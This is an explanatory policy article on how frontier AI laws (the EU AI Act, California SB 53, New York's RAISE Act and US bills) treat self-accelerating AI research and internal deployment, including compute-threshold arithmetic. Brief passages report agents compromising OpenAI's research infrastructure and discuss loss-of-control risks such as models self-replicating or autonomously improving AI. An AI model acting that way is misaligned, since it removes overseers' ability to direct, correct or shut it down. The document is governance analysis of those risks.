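# Frontier AI regulation and self-accelerating AI development

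## What self-accelerating AI development is and how rules can reach it

Self-accelerating AI development is a process in which AI systems speed up the making of better AI systems, which then speed it up further. It depends on automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of AI research and development, from writing code to choosing and running experiments. The computer scientist I. J. Good wrote in 1964 that the first smarter-than-human machine would set off an "intelligence explosion", but the practice is recent. It is under way at companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which build frontier models (general-purpose models near the limit of current capability). Governments have begun to regulate these companies, mostly through duties that start when a model reaches the public. Whether those duties also cover the research before release depends on how self-accelerating development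 works and on how each rule defines its starting point.

### How the loop runs

A company trains a model and gives it to its own staff first. Engineers use it to write and debug the code for the next training run, and researchers use it to set up, monitor and analyse experiments. The model also helps to make training material. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes an employee of a frontier company who used internal tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself. If this work produces a better model, staff give it longer and harder tasks, and the next round starts with more of the work automated.

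Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the company's history into stages. People wrote all the code until 2023. Then chatbots supplied short snippets, and from 2025 coding agents (models that use tools and work through a task step by step) edited whole files. Agents now run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. In the last stage, which Anthropic calls "closing the loop" and does not date, agents build and train new models themselves.

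### Assistance, directed automation and recursive self-improvement

People often use the same name for three situations. In AI assistance, a human researcher does the work and a model helps with parts of it, such as finding a bug. In automated research under human direction, a person sets the goal and a model does most of the work. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems propose, carry out and evaluate changes with little or no human involvement.

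The line between assistance and directed automation is a matter of degree. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, proposes a scale for it, breaking AI research into more than sixty tasks and rating each from 0 to 5. At 2 the AI "assists" and a human drives and reviews everything. At 3 it "collaborates", doing large chunks under close direction. At 4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level request while a human supervises, corrects and approves. At 5 it works from end to end with little or no human involvement. The ratings are Epoch's own and, as the group admits, quite subjective. Rating each task separately is useful because a company could easily be at 4 for debugging and at 1 for deciding what to research.

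OpenAI's current systems are examples of directed automation. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's next goal, for March 2028, is an automated researcher, which Fortune (2026) described as able to set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. OpenAI still expects humans to supervise it, so even that system would not, on its own, be recursive self-improvement in the strict sense.

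An Anthropic experiment from April 2026 shows how far directed automation can go. The company asked a group of Claude agents to work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. Anthropic also says the result did not transfer cleanly to models at production scale.

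"Recursive self-improvement" is the least clearly defined of the terms. Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reports that some leading companies use it for any feedback from AI into model improvement, and others only for a fully autonomous process. In the same article, the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun points out that the loose sense describes something that has been going on for years, because engineers have long used one generation of models to help write the code for the next. A legal duty that used this meaning would apply to practically every AI developer today. In a review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, objected that the company's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before research is fully automatic. A rule that used the strict meaning could therefore miss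 much of the speed-up it was meant to cover.

A more practical test is who checks each change. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) sorted 1,250 papers partly by whether a person reviews every change, an automatic signal approves changes while people audit the outcomes, or no human reviews anything. Nearly all the papers fell into the second group. This is weaker evidence about the frontier companies, because outsiders know their practices only from what the companies publish.

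### What could slow the loop

Faster coding speeds up overall progress by a smaller factor, because the parts of a job that do not get faster limit the overall speedup. This is Amdahl's law. If AI does nine-tenths of a research project ten times as fast and people do the rest at the old speed, the project takes 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 of the original time. It runs a little over five times as fast, and no improvement in the AI's share can make it more than ten times as fast. This has already happened at Anthropic, where human code review became the bottleneck as Claude produced more code.

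Computing power (compute) is an obvious limit, and OpenAI expects it may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. Experiments also take time to run, however quickly a model writes the code for them. The need for someone or something to judge the results may be the hardest limit to remove. Chen and colleagues found that models can train on their own output where a checker exists, as in code and mathematics, but that the method degrades without one. People also still do much of the steering. In OpenAI's records, over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours involved at least one intervention.

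Experts disagree about how well these limits will hold. Some participants in the Georgetown workshop expected compounding gains, while others expected an early plateau. Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the disagreement, because one side sees lasting obstacles where the other sees the next things to automate. Participants still broadly agreed that explosive growth is possible and warrants preparation now. Regulators therefore have to choose rules before they know which side is right.

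### Internal use and why it is awkward for regulators

The loop depends on companies using their own models internally, whether or not they ever release them. Many writers call this internal deployment. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, an influential early report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) predicted that the most advanced systems would be used inside their developers first, and that some might never be released. Their reasoning was largely economic. AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable labour these companies have, so a model that can do their work gives its owner a lead, which the owner can use to get further ahead. At some point, a company may benefit more from keeping its best model to itself than from releasing it.

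Stix and colleagues defined internal deployment as making a system available *exclusively* to the organisation that develops it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object that "exclusively" leaves out models that a company sells and also uses for its most sensitive work. They instead count any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models or maintaining core infrastructure. This seems the better definition for regulation, because a rule for exclusively internal systems could miss Claude Code and Codex, coding tools that feature in Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts of their own research but are also commercial products.

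Internal use of AI models is awkward for regulators partly because of timing. Product rules tend to assume that a product does little before it goes on sale, but a model may already have helped build its successor by then. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe internal use as upstream of release because what a company does with its models in-house shapes which products exist later and how soon.

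Outsiders also see very little of a company's internal models, which don't generate the user reports, independent tests, press coverage and scrutiny from competitors that public models do. The public learns only what the company decides to publish. Toner and colleagues warn that an enormous acceleration could happen in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start to operate outside the company.

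Finally, the internal versions often have fewer safeguards. Kwon and Casper note that companies often do research with "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. Such systems may also have access that no customer gets, which lets them read the company's private code, change experimental code, launch training runs and call on other AI systems. Companies accept the extra risk because the users are employees and because unrestricted models are more useful. The risk materialized at OpenAI in July 2026, when agents compromised its research infrastructure and the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training.

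### Where a rule can attach

Every legal duty needs a trigger, and for frontier AI there are six main candidates. The table takes most of its examples from the four frameworks that Kwon and Casper compared. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are state laws. The EU AI Act is a binding regulation, which Kwon and Casper read together with its Code of Practice, a voluntary set of detailed measures for companies that sign it. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act is a bill in the US Congress.

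| Point | What starts the duty | Example | Weakness for automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Being a company of a certain kind or size | New York: large frontier developers register with the state | Identifies the company but not its internal models |
| Training run | Using a set amount of compute | Federal bill: a system of 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP) | Takes no account of gains after training |
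| Internal use | Running the model in-house | California: quarterly summaries of risk from internal use | Depends on how much use counts |
| Release | Giving outsiders access | California and New York: a transparency report before a new model goes out | Comes after the research |
| Incident | A dangerous event | EU code: reports of serious incidents at any stage of a model's life | Reveals failures but not the ordinary work that led to them |
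| Harm | Injury or damage | A lawsuit for compensation | Comes last, and someone must trace the cause |

The big advantage of a compute threshold (the amount of training computation above which duties apply) is that a company can work out in advance whether it will exceed the threshold. But Charnock and colleagues point out that the compute used to run a model can raise its abilities far beyond what its training compute would suggest. Better tools can do the same, and a research company has strong reasons to supply both.

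Rules have traditionally applied when a model is released, but whether they reach further can depend on the meaning of "deploy". Stix and colleagues examined more than twenty enacted and proposed texts in the United States and the EU and concluded that in most of them "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release. These are possible readings, and a court might not adopt them. Some statutes rule out the broader reading. According to Kwon and Casper, SB 53 and the RAISE Act define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party and deal with internal use in separate provisions.

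### Three questions to ask of any rule

Kwon and Casper found three gaps across the four frameworks: unclear scope, assessments made at a single point in time, and regulators' lack of information. Readers can check any other law, bill or company policy for the same gaps.

1. Does running a model inside the company start a duty, and is it clear when?
2. If the system changes after an assessment, what triggers a new one, and who decides that the change is big enough?
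3. How would the regulator learn that the system exists, and can anyone check what the company reports?

The two state laws are the most explicit about scope. Both require large developers to review their risk assessments before they use a frontier model "extensively" inside the company. Neither defines the word, which could refer to how long or how much the company uses the model, or how far it relies on the output. The EU Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but its rules for general-purpose *models* apply once a model is placed on the market, meaning first made available in the Union. Kwon and Casper think the Act still covers most internal models once a company builds them into a working system, though they describe key boundaries as untested. The federal bill has a clearer gap. It requires every covered developer to hand over material on request, but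 its ban on non-compliant deployment applies only when a system leaves the developer's custody.

Kwon and Casper give an example of the trouble with fixed assessments. A company assesses a system in January, then spends February fine-tuning it daily and connecting it to new tools. By March the system may be substantially different, yet no single change was large enough, by the company's own criteria, to require a disclosure. California and New York require quarterly reports, which limits the delay, but it is doubtful that three months is short enough. ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026) reports that the share of Anthropic's model research that Claude "leads" went from nothing to about a quarter in six months. The EU code ties reassessment to changes in the model and its use, which fits continuous development better, but the company still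 judges which changes are material.

The information gap is partly circular, because a regulator needs to know that a company or system falls under the law before it can demand documents, and the facts that would show this (training compute, capabilities, actual use) are in those documents. New York's register helps identify the companies but does not list their internal systems. California protects certain whistleblowers, and both states receive confidential risk summaries, but Kwon and Casper found no independent means of verifying the summaries in either state. Charnock and colleagues report that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies what a company should disclose about its internal models. By contrast, the US nuclear regulator has on-site inspectors with access to live monitoring data, and drug companies submit their trial plans before testing begins.

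Better drafting would close some of these gaps, but part of the difficulty comes from the work itself. A model that debugs its successor's training run is both a research tool and a working system. A broad research exemption would let companies call almost anything research, while a narrow one would require paperwork for ordinary experiments. Kwon and Casper describe two ways to avoid relying on the research label, without choosing between them. Duties could depend on function, meaning whether the company relies on the system's work, whether the system can reach sensitive infrastructure, and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. Or they could start once the total compute used to run the model reaches a fixed amount. The functional test follows the risk more closely, but the regulator has to depend on the company's own description. The compute threshold is easier to verify and harder to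 game, but it may cover harmless systems and miss dangerous ones.

Their analysis is a reading of legal texts as they stood in January 2026, and it offers no evidence that any company has kept a model in-house to avoid a duty. Some of the texts have changed since, so the answers above need checking against the current wording.

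## Checking whether a developer and a model fall under the rules

Whether a frontier AI law applies depends mostly on how much computing went into training the model. The American laws add a financial test, because their heavier duties, including reports on internal use, apply only to large companies.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Model test | Developer test | Who can change the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
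| EU AI Act | In force | Above 10^25 FLOP, presumption of "systemic risk" | No revenue test | The European Commission, in either direction |
| California SB 53 | In force | Above 10^26 operations | "Large": annual revenue over $500 million | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state department |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | Above 10^26 operations | "Large": annual revenue over $500 million | The legislature |
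| Illinois SB 315 | Starts 1 January 2027 | Above 10^26 operations | "Large": annual revenue over $500 million | The legislature |
| Federal FRONTIER bill | Proposed | Above 10^26 operations | Over 36 months, "large": revenue over $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion; "very large": over $5 billion and at least $10 billion | A Commerce Department official, upwards only |

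The AI Act itself sets the EU figure, in the provision on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The Act presumes that a model above that figure is as capable as the most advanced models and therefore poses systemic risk. The company can contest this, and the Commission can designate a model below the figure. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains a much lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, which helps identify general-purpose models. Their developers have lighter duties, such as documentation and a copyright policy.

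The state laws follow the pattern of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model on which it intends to use enough compute to cross the bill's threshold. It becomes a "large" one if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same compute and revenue thresholds. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

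Many summaries of the New York law are out of date. The original version, which JD Supra described, defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on compute, and it covered some smaller models trained on the output of larger ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced both tests with California's.

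All of these laws cover only general models, so a chess program falls outside them however much compute its training took. New York's law is also limited to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state, so it might not apply to a model that a company builds and uses entirely elsewhere.

### How to estimate training compute

For each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data, each parameter of a language model takes part in about six operations. Two of them produce the model's prediction and four work out how to correct it. This gives a simple formula:

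training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula for dense models, which use every parameter on every token. Other designs use only some of their parameters on each token, so only these *active* parameters count in the formula.

A company can also estimate compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they reach. This is often easier for reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and training makes the successful ones more likely. The six-operations rule works poorly here because a company may generate far more text than it trains on.

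The Commission accepts any estimation method that the company believes is accurate to within 30%. It expects an estimate before the main training run starts, and a notification within two weeks if the total will exceed the threshold. California and New York do not prescribe a method or a margin of error.

### What each law counts

All of these rules count the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the original training run. The European Commission also counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data, unless the data is public. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The American texts do not mention synthetic data, and it is unclear whether their phrase "other material modifications" would cover it.

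The Commission leaves out compute used for safety tests, for training reward models (which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning) and for failed experiments with synthetic data. It also leaves out exploratory research that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans". This last exclusion may not cover automated AI research. If AI agents run the experiments and apply the results themselves, it is not obvious that a human has learnt anything, so the compute might count towards the next model. The guidelines do not address this case, and they are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines are dated 18 July 2025, but Mayer Brown (2026) gives 18 July 2026, which could be a mistake or the date of a revised version.

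In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. The American definitions add the compute from the original training run to the compute from any later changes "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", but they do not make clear whether the original run counts when another company paid for it. If it does, a small amount of fine-tuning on a very large open model could make a company a frontier developer.

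### A worked example

Take a model with 4 × 10^11 active parameters and 2 × 10^13 training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is almost five times the EU threshold and a little under half the American one. The company would have to notify the Commission in the EU, but the model would not count as a frontier model in California.

If the company then adds 6 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning, the total rises to 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP, only 8% above the American threshold. The reinforcement learning would take 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips about four weeks, on the Commission's assumptions about chip speed and utilisation. With so small a margin, an estimate made in good faith could easily put the model below the threshold. The company could also end the reinforcement learning slightly early so that the law doesn't apply.

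Suppose research then makes every stage of training three times as efficient. An equally capable successor needs only 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the American threshold. Another threefold gain brings the figure to 1.2 × 10^25, and one more brings it to 4 × 10^24, which is below the EU threshold too.

The same arithmetic applies to a company that keeps its compute constant. After one threefold gain in training efficiency, it can stay just under 10^26 and train a model that would previously have needed almost 3 × 10^26. The capability a model can reach while staying under a fixed compute threshold therefore rises as fast as training methods improve.

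Self-accelerating development is a particular problem for these laws because it can make their thresholds go out of date faster. If efficiency triples every year, the California threshold will be out of date by a factor of three by the next annual review. If automated research cuts the tripling time to four months, the factor will be 27. These rates are only illustrations, but California does review its threshold annually, and each review produces only a recommendation that the legislature still has to pass.

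Leading companies have so far tended to use efficiency gains to build better models rather than cheaper ones, so their flagship models are likely to stay above the compute threshold. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations now, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The models that drop below the threshold are more likely to come from smaller developers, or to be ones that large companies build for their own use.

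### Inference, distillation and small research models

Training compute also misses much of what makes a model useful for research, including inference, the compute used to run a model after training. Chen and colleagues cite work showing that extra compute for revision and search at this stage can improve results more than putting the same compute into a larger model. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so if the model in the example produced 10^14 tokens of research work in a year, it would use 8 × 10^25 FLOP, more than its original training run. This compute would count towards the thresholds only if the output became training data, and in the United States it might not count even then.

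Distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from a larger "teacher", creates another gap because the EU method leaves out the compute that trained the teacher. A student might have 5 × 10^10 parameters and train on 2 × 10^13 tokens, a tenth of them generated by the model in the example. Its training would take 6 × 10^24 FLOP and generating the teacher's tokens would add 1.6 × 10^24, for a total of 7.6 × 10^24. That is below every systemic-risk or frontier threshold in the table, even though the student may have inherited much of the ability of a model that was above all of them. If the teacher had generated all the tokens, generating them would have taken 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, enough by itself to put the student over the EU threshold.

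The Commission could argue that some student models are still legally part of their teachers. It treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, and it mentions distillation as a technique that blurs the boundaries between models. That argument is weaker for the student here, which had a large training run of its own. New York's original law covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, but the 2026 amendments removed that provision.

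Small research models may be the most important gap in how the laws cover automated AI research. A model that only writes training code or searches for better algorithms may not be general enough to fall under the laws. A company can also run thousands of small experiments without coming near a compute threshold, because the laws do not add up compute across separate models.

This matters even at the largest companies, which the laws cover anyway. In California, a company that has trained one frontier model remains a frontier developer, but the main duties, including the reports on internal use, apply to its *frontier models*. A highly efficient internal research model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations would fall outside those duties, even if the company filed every required report about its public models. The California Legislature anticipated part of this problem in a finding that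 models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

### The case for compute thresholds

Despite these problems, compute thresholds are hard to replace. They are easy to apply because a company already tracks its chips and plans its training runs, and a regulator can tell that a model is covered without testing it. The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for capability but still considers a criterion that includes it the most suitable approach at present.

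Compute thresholds can also be applied before a model is finished, unlike any test of the finished model. California's legislature requires the state department that reviews the definitions to consider whether a developer can tell in advance that it is covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute does well on the first two criteria, but it is harder for outsiders to verify because leading companies seldom publish the parameter and token counts needed to calculate it.

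Finally, a natural reply to the worked example is that governments can adjust the numbers, but how convincing this is depends on who has the power to do so. The EU's arrangement is the most flexible on paper, because the Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect changes such as better algorithms. In practice, the Commission has been slow. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon pass the threshold and that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

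In the United States, the state agencies can only recommend changes. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce change the thresholds by regulation. The Under Secretary would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency but could only raise the thresholds. This is odd, because better algorithms are the main reason to lower the compute threshold. The bill was still in committee in September 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). A separate bill, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, subject to a joint resolution of Congress.

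Compute is getting cheaper while algorithms improve, and even a regulator with full powers could not correct for both with a single compute threshold. Cheaper compute brings more ordinary models over the threshold, which is a reason to raise it, but better algorithms let more capable models stay below it, which is a reason to lower it.

### Capability, company size and spending

One alternative is to regulate models by what they can do. This would cover the efficient successor in the example, the distilled student and perhaps the specialised research model. The EU already does this in part, since its compute threshold only creates a presumption about capability.

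But someone has to choose the tests, run them and keep them current, and the results arrive after training, when the company may already be using the model internally. The EU's version also compares each model with the most advanced ones, a standard the Commission expects to rise over time. A model could therefore stop qualifying because its rivals had improved, even if it was no safer. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that an internal document had moved the detailed criteria for designating models down the list of priorities for 2026. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the compute threshold among the items that stayed on the list.

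Another option is to regulate the developer. Once a company qualified, its duties would cover all its significant AI work, whatever the size of each model. This suits automated AI research well, because the risk comes from a whole research operation that may use many models. It would also remove the incentive to keep a particular training run just below a regulatory threshold. But this approach would cover a lot of harmless work at large companies and could miss a small team with a very efficient method.

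The revenue tests in current American law apply in addition to the compute test, so they can only exclude companies. Revenue is also a poor measure of research capacity. A well-funded laboratory that sells nothing and uses its models only to build better ones could have the most advanced system in the world and still not be a "large" developer in California, unless an affiliate had the revenue. It would not have to submit the quarterly reports on internal use, even though it used its models only internally. The calendar-year rule adds a delay, since a company whose revenue passes $500 million in February does not become "large" until the following January.

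Research spending is a better guide than revenue to which developers should count as "large". The FRONTIER bill counts what a company and its affiliates spend on AI development over three years and updates the calculation every month, so its spending test would include a company that invests heavily before it earns much. But the bill also requires more than $50 million in revenue over the same period, which excludes a laboratory that sells nothing from the "large" tier. Dropping the revenue requirement would be a simple fix.

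Companies have some freedom in deciding which costs to attribute to AI, so a regulator using a spending test would have to check their accounts. A more fundamental problem is that spending thresholds can erode for the same reason that compute thresholds do, because automated research may let a company achieve more with less money. They should erode more slowly at the companies that matter most, since a developer can cut the cost of one model threefold without cutting its total budget. For automated AI research, the most promising design is probably to identify the developer by either compute or spending, and to apply the duties to every model that does significant research work inside it. The main difficulty would then be defining significant research work, which is much harder to measure than FLOP.

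## European Union: whether internal use for AI research is covered

A model far above the EU's compute threshold may still fall outside the AI Act if its developer only uses it in-house. Unlike California's SB 53, the Act has no express rule on internal use. In *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, an article-by-article legal commentary, Pistillo (2026) leans towards reading the Act as covering most internal use, but considers the question open.

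Two features of the Act make it harder to tell whether internal use is covered. First, the Act has separate rules for AI *models* and AI *systems*. Under recital 97, a model becomes a system when a company adds components such as a user interface. The safety duties on frontier developers apply to models, but some of the Act's broadest scope provisions cover only systems. Second, several of the best arguments about internal use come from recitals, the numbered explanations in the Act's preamble. A court can use a recital to interpret the Act's binding articles but not to depart from them.

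### The research exemptions

Article 2(6) of the AI Act exempts any system or model specifically built and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo reads this narrowly: "sole" excludes a model with any other use, so a frontier model that runs experiments in-house and also writes code for customers does not qualify. Under Recital 25, every other system that a company uses for research remains subject to the Act. The recital also distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research.

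The hard case is a specialised model that a company builds and uses only to improve its next models. Whether the Act covers it depends on the meaning of "scientific", which the Act does not define. Pistillo borrows a test from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which also distinguishes scientific from product-oriented research. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes scaling up production in a pilot plant. This suggests judging research by its scale and purpose. Training a model to misbehave so that researchers can study the failure would probably be scientific on both counts. Making better use of a company's chips, or designing reinforcement learning to fix weaknesses in its current models, would be product-oriented, as would much of the automated research at frontier companies.

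The analogy with chemicals has limits. Some plainly scientific projects are enormous; Pistillo's example is the Large Hadron Collider. The GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, describes scientific research broadly enough to include technological development and privately funded work, so a developer would surely cite that instead. Purpose is also an unreliable test, because an AI system could discover a new training method in the abstract and the company could then use it for its next flagship model. Since the exemption covers systems *or* models, a company might also build a research-only system around a general model and claim the exemption for the system.

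Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a system or model before the company puts it into service or places it on the market. It does not exempt work that the model does. Suppose a company uses model A to run experiments for training model B. Article 2(8) exempts the company's work on B until the company puts B into service or places it on the market. But the company is already using A, so if internal use counts as putting a system into service, the exemption for A has ended. It is also unclear whether the exemption covers all activities before deployment, from early planning to the last round of fine-tuning, or only some of them.

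### Placing on the market and putting into service

Under Article 3(11), a company puts an AI system into service when it supplies the system for first use, either to someone else or "for own use in the Union". The Act's definition of an AI system does not distinguish between internal and outside users, so a company that gives staff in its Paris office an agent to run experiments has probably put a system into service.

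However, that brings only the AI system under the Act. The Act's duties for systems fall mainly on listed high-risk uses such as hiring and policing, and AI research is not among them. The relevant duties are those for general-purpose models. For models, Article 2(1) mentions only placing on the market, and a company's lawyer would argue that lawmakers deliberately left out "putting into service". IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, takes the narrow view that the Act regulates only models on the EU market.

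A company places a model on the market only if it supplies the model for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", with or without payment. Pistillo shows how a lawyer could read this definition broadly enough to include a model that no one outside the company uses. The Commission's guide to EU product rules describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context. The EU's deforestation regulation includes goods that a trader uses in its own business. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models even give use for internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market.

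Pistillo has doubts about this argument because it departs from the ordinary meaning of the phrase and leaves little difference between "placing on the market" and "putting into service". Nobody has settled what "on the Union market" requires when the supplier and the user are the same company.

### Article 3(63) and recital 97

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose model by its generality and the wide range of tasks it can do, but excludes models that companies use for "research, development or prototyping activities" before placing them on the market. This exclusion is probably the best argument against coverage. Read literally, it applies to a model doing AI research inside the company that developed it, and it applies indefinitely if the company never places the model on the market.

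However, Recital 97 contains a narrower version of the exclusion, limited to models that companies use for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. The exclusion may also be meant for models that are the subject of research, such as prototypes, rather than finished models used to conduct it. The text allows either reading, and no court has ruled on which is correct.

Recital 97 also contains the best argument for coverage. If a company integrates its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. Pistillo finds this more persuasive than stretching the ordinary definition, partly because it matches how companies work. A model needs access to code, computing power and other tools to do much research, and adding these makes it part of a system. Once staff start using that system, the model counts as placed on the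 market and the exclusion in Article 3(63) no longer applies. Otherwise, the Act would oddly cover an internal system built on a weak, specialised model but not one built on the most capable general model. However, the argument depends on a recital, and the company would reply that a recital cannot add "putting into service" to an article that leaves it out.

Recital 97 also exempts a company from duties for its own model if it uses the model only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. For automated AI research, the dispute would be about whether the model's work is "essential". A company could sell the same products without a model that finds bugs in its training code. But a model that does a large part of the research behind the next commercial release is much closer to essential, so a company's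 claim to the exception weakens as it automates more of its research.

Frontier developers may not be able to use this exception. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, it does not extend to models with systemic risk. That answer is not binding, and a company that loses the exception can still argue that the Act does not cover its model because it never placed the model on the market. But the answer suggests that the Commission would not readily accept internal use as a defence.

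### Unreleased models, early internal use and research abroad

The Act is hardest to apply to a model that its developer never releases. The Commission would have to rely mainly on recital 97 and show that the company had built the model into a working system and put it to use in the Union. The better reading of the text seems to be that the Act covers a frontier research agent with users in a European office, but a court could easily disagree. The Act would not cover a model used only in experiments and never built into a working system.

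Coverage is clearer for internal versions of a released model. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the safety part of the Code of Practice, defines a model to include its most advanced versions, versions with few or no safeguards, and widely used versions. A company that has signed the Code therefore can't treat its unrestricted in-house copy of a public model as a separate model.

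When a company uses a model internally and plans to release it later, the dispute is mostly about when its full risk report is due. The report is due at release if only public release counts as placing on the market, or when staff start using the system if internal integration counts. GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release, and METR estimated in 2026 that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. Either way, the company must notify the Commission of a very large training run early on, and the Code applies throughout development. But the model may have done months of research before the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, receives the detailed assessment.

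The European Commission explains that the rules apply to any provider that places a model on the Union market, even if its headquarters are elsewhere. Where the company uses the model may matter more than where it is based. Article 2(1)(b) covers people and organisations in the Union that use an AI system under their own authority, so an internal coding agent built in California could fall under the Act if European staff work with it. Article 2(1)(c) covers systems abroad if someone uses their output in the Union. Pistillo gives the example of a foreign company whose research agent runs overseas and produces results that its European staff use.

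Both provisions, however, refer to systems, not models. The recital 97 argument applies only if the company has put a system into service, and Article 3(11) limits own use to use in the Union. If a company keeps its research agents and their users in the United States and sends only the findings to colleagues in Europe, the system might fall under the Act without triggering any duties for the model inside it. It would be harder to argue that the next model, once the company sells it in Europe, is output of the system that helped build it, because the Act describes output as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. To be safe, a company could bar its European staff from using its internal agents and their results.

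### Duties once the Act covers a model

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. These duties are binding, and the Code's safety and security chapter sets out one way to meet them. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. X signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta did not sign, so it must meet Article 55 in some other way.

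Signatories must assess four named risks for every covered model: weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The chapter defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible causes include a model "autonomously creating or improving AI models". A separate list of capabilities that can be sources of systemic risk includes the ability to automate AI research and development and the ability to self-replicate or self-improve.

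Faster research is not one of the four named risks. If a company's agents tripled the speed of its research, the company would have to consider whether this made loss of control or another serious harm more likely. If it concluded that its staff were still in control and the other risks were acceptable, the chapter would not require it to slow down. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, so a company could add acceleration to its list, but that decision would largely be its own.

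Measure 4.2 comes closest to a pause. Signatories continue developing, releasing or using a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. This clearly covers work inside the company, but each company sets its own test of what is acceptable. For the named risks, the test must include measurable levels of capability, at least one of which the model has not reached, and a safety margin for later improvements and for evaluations that understate what the model can do. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, the company must add safeguards and reassess the model before it proceeds. The specific restrictions in the measure all concern the market, such as delaying a release or recalling the model.

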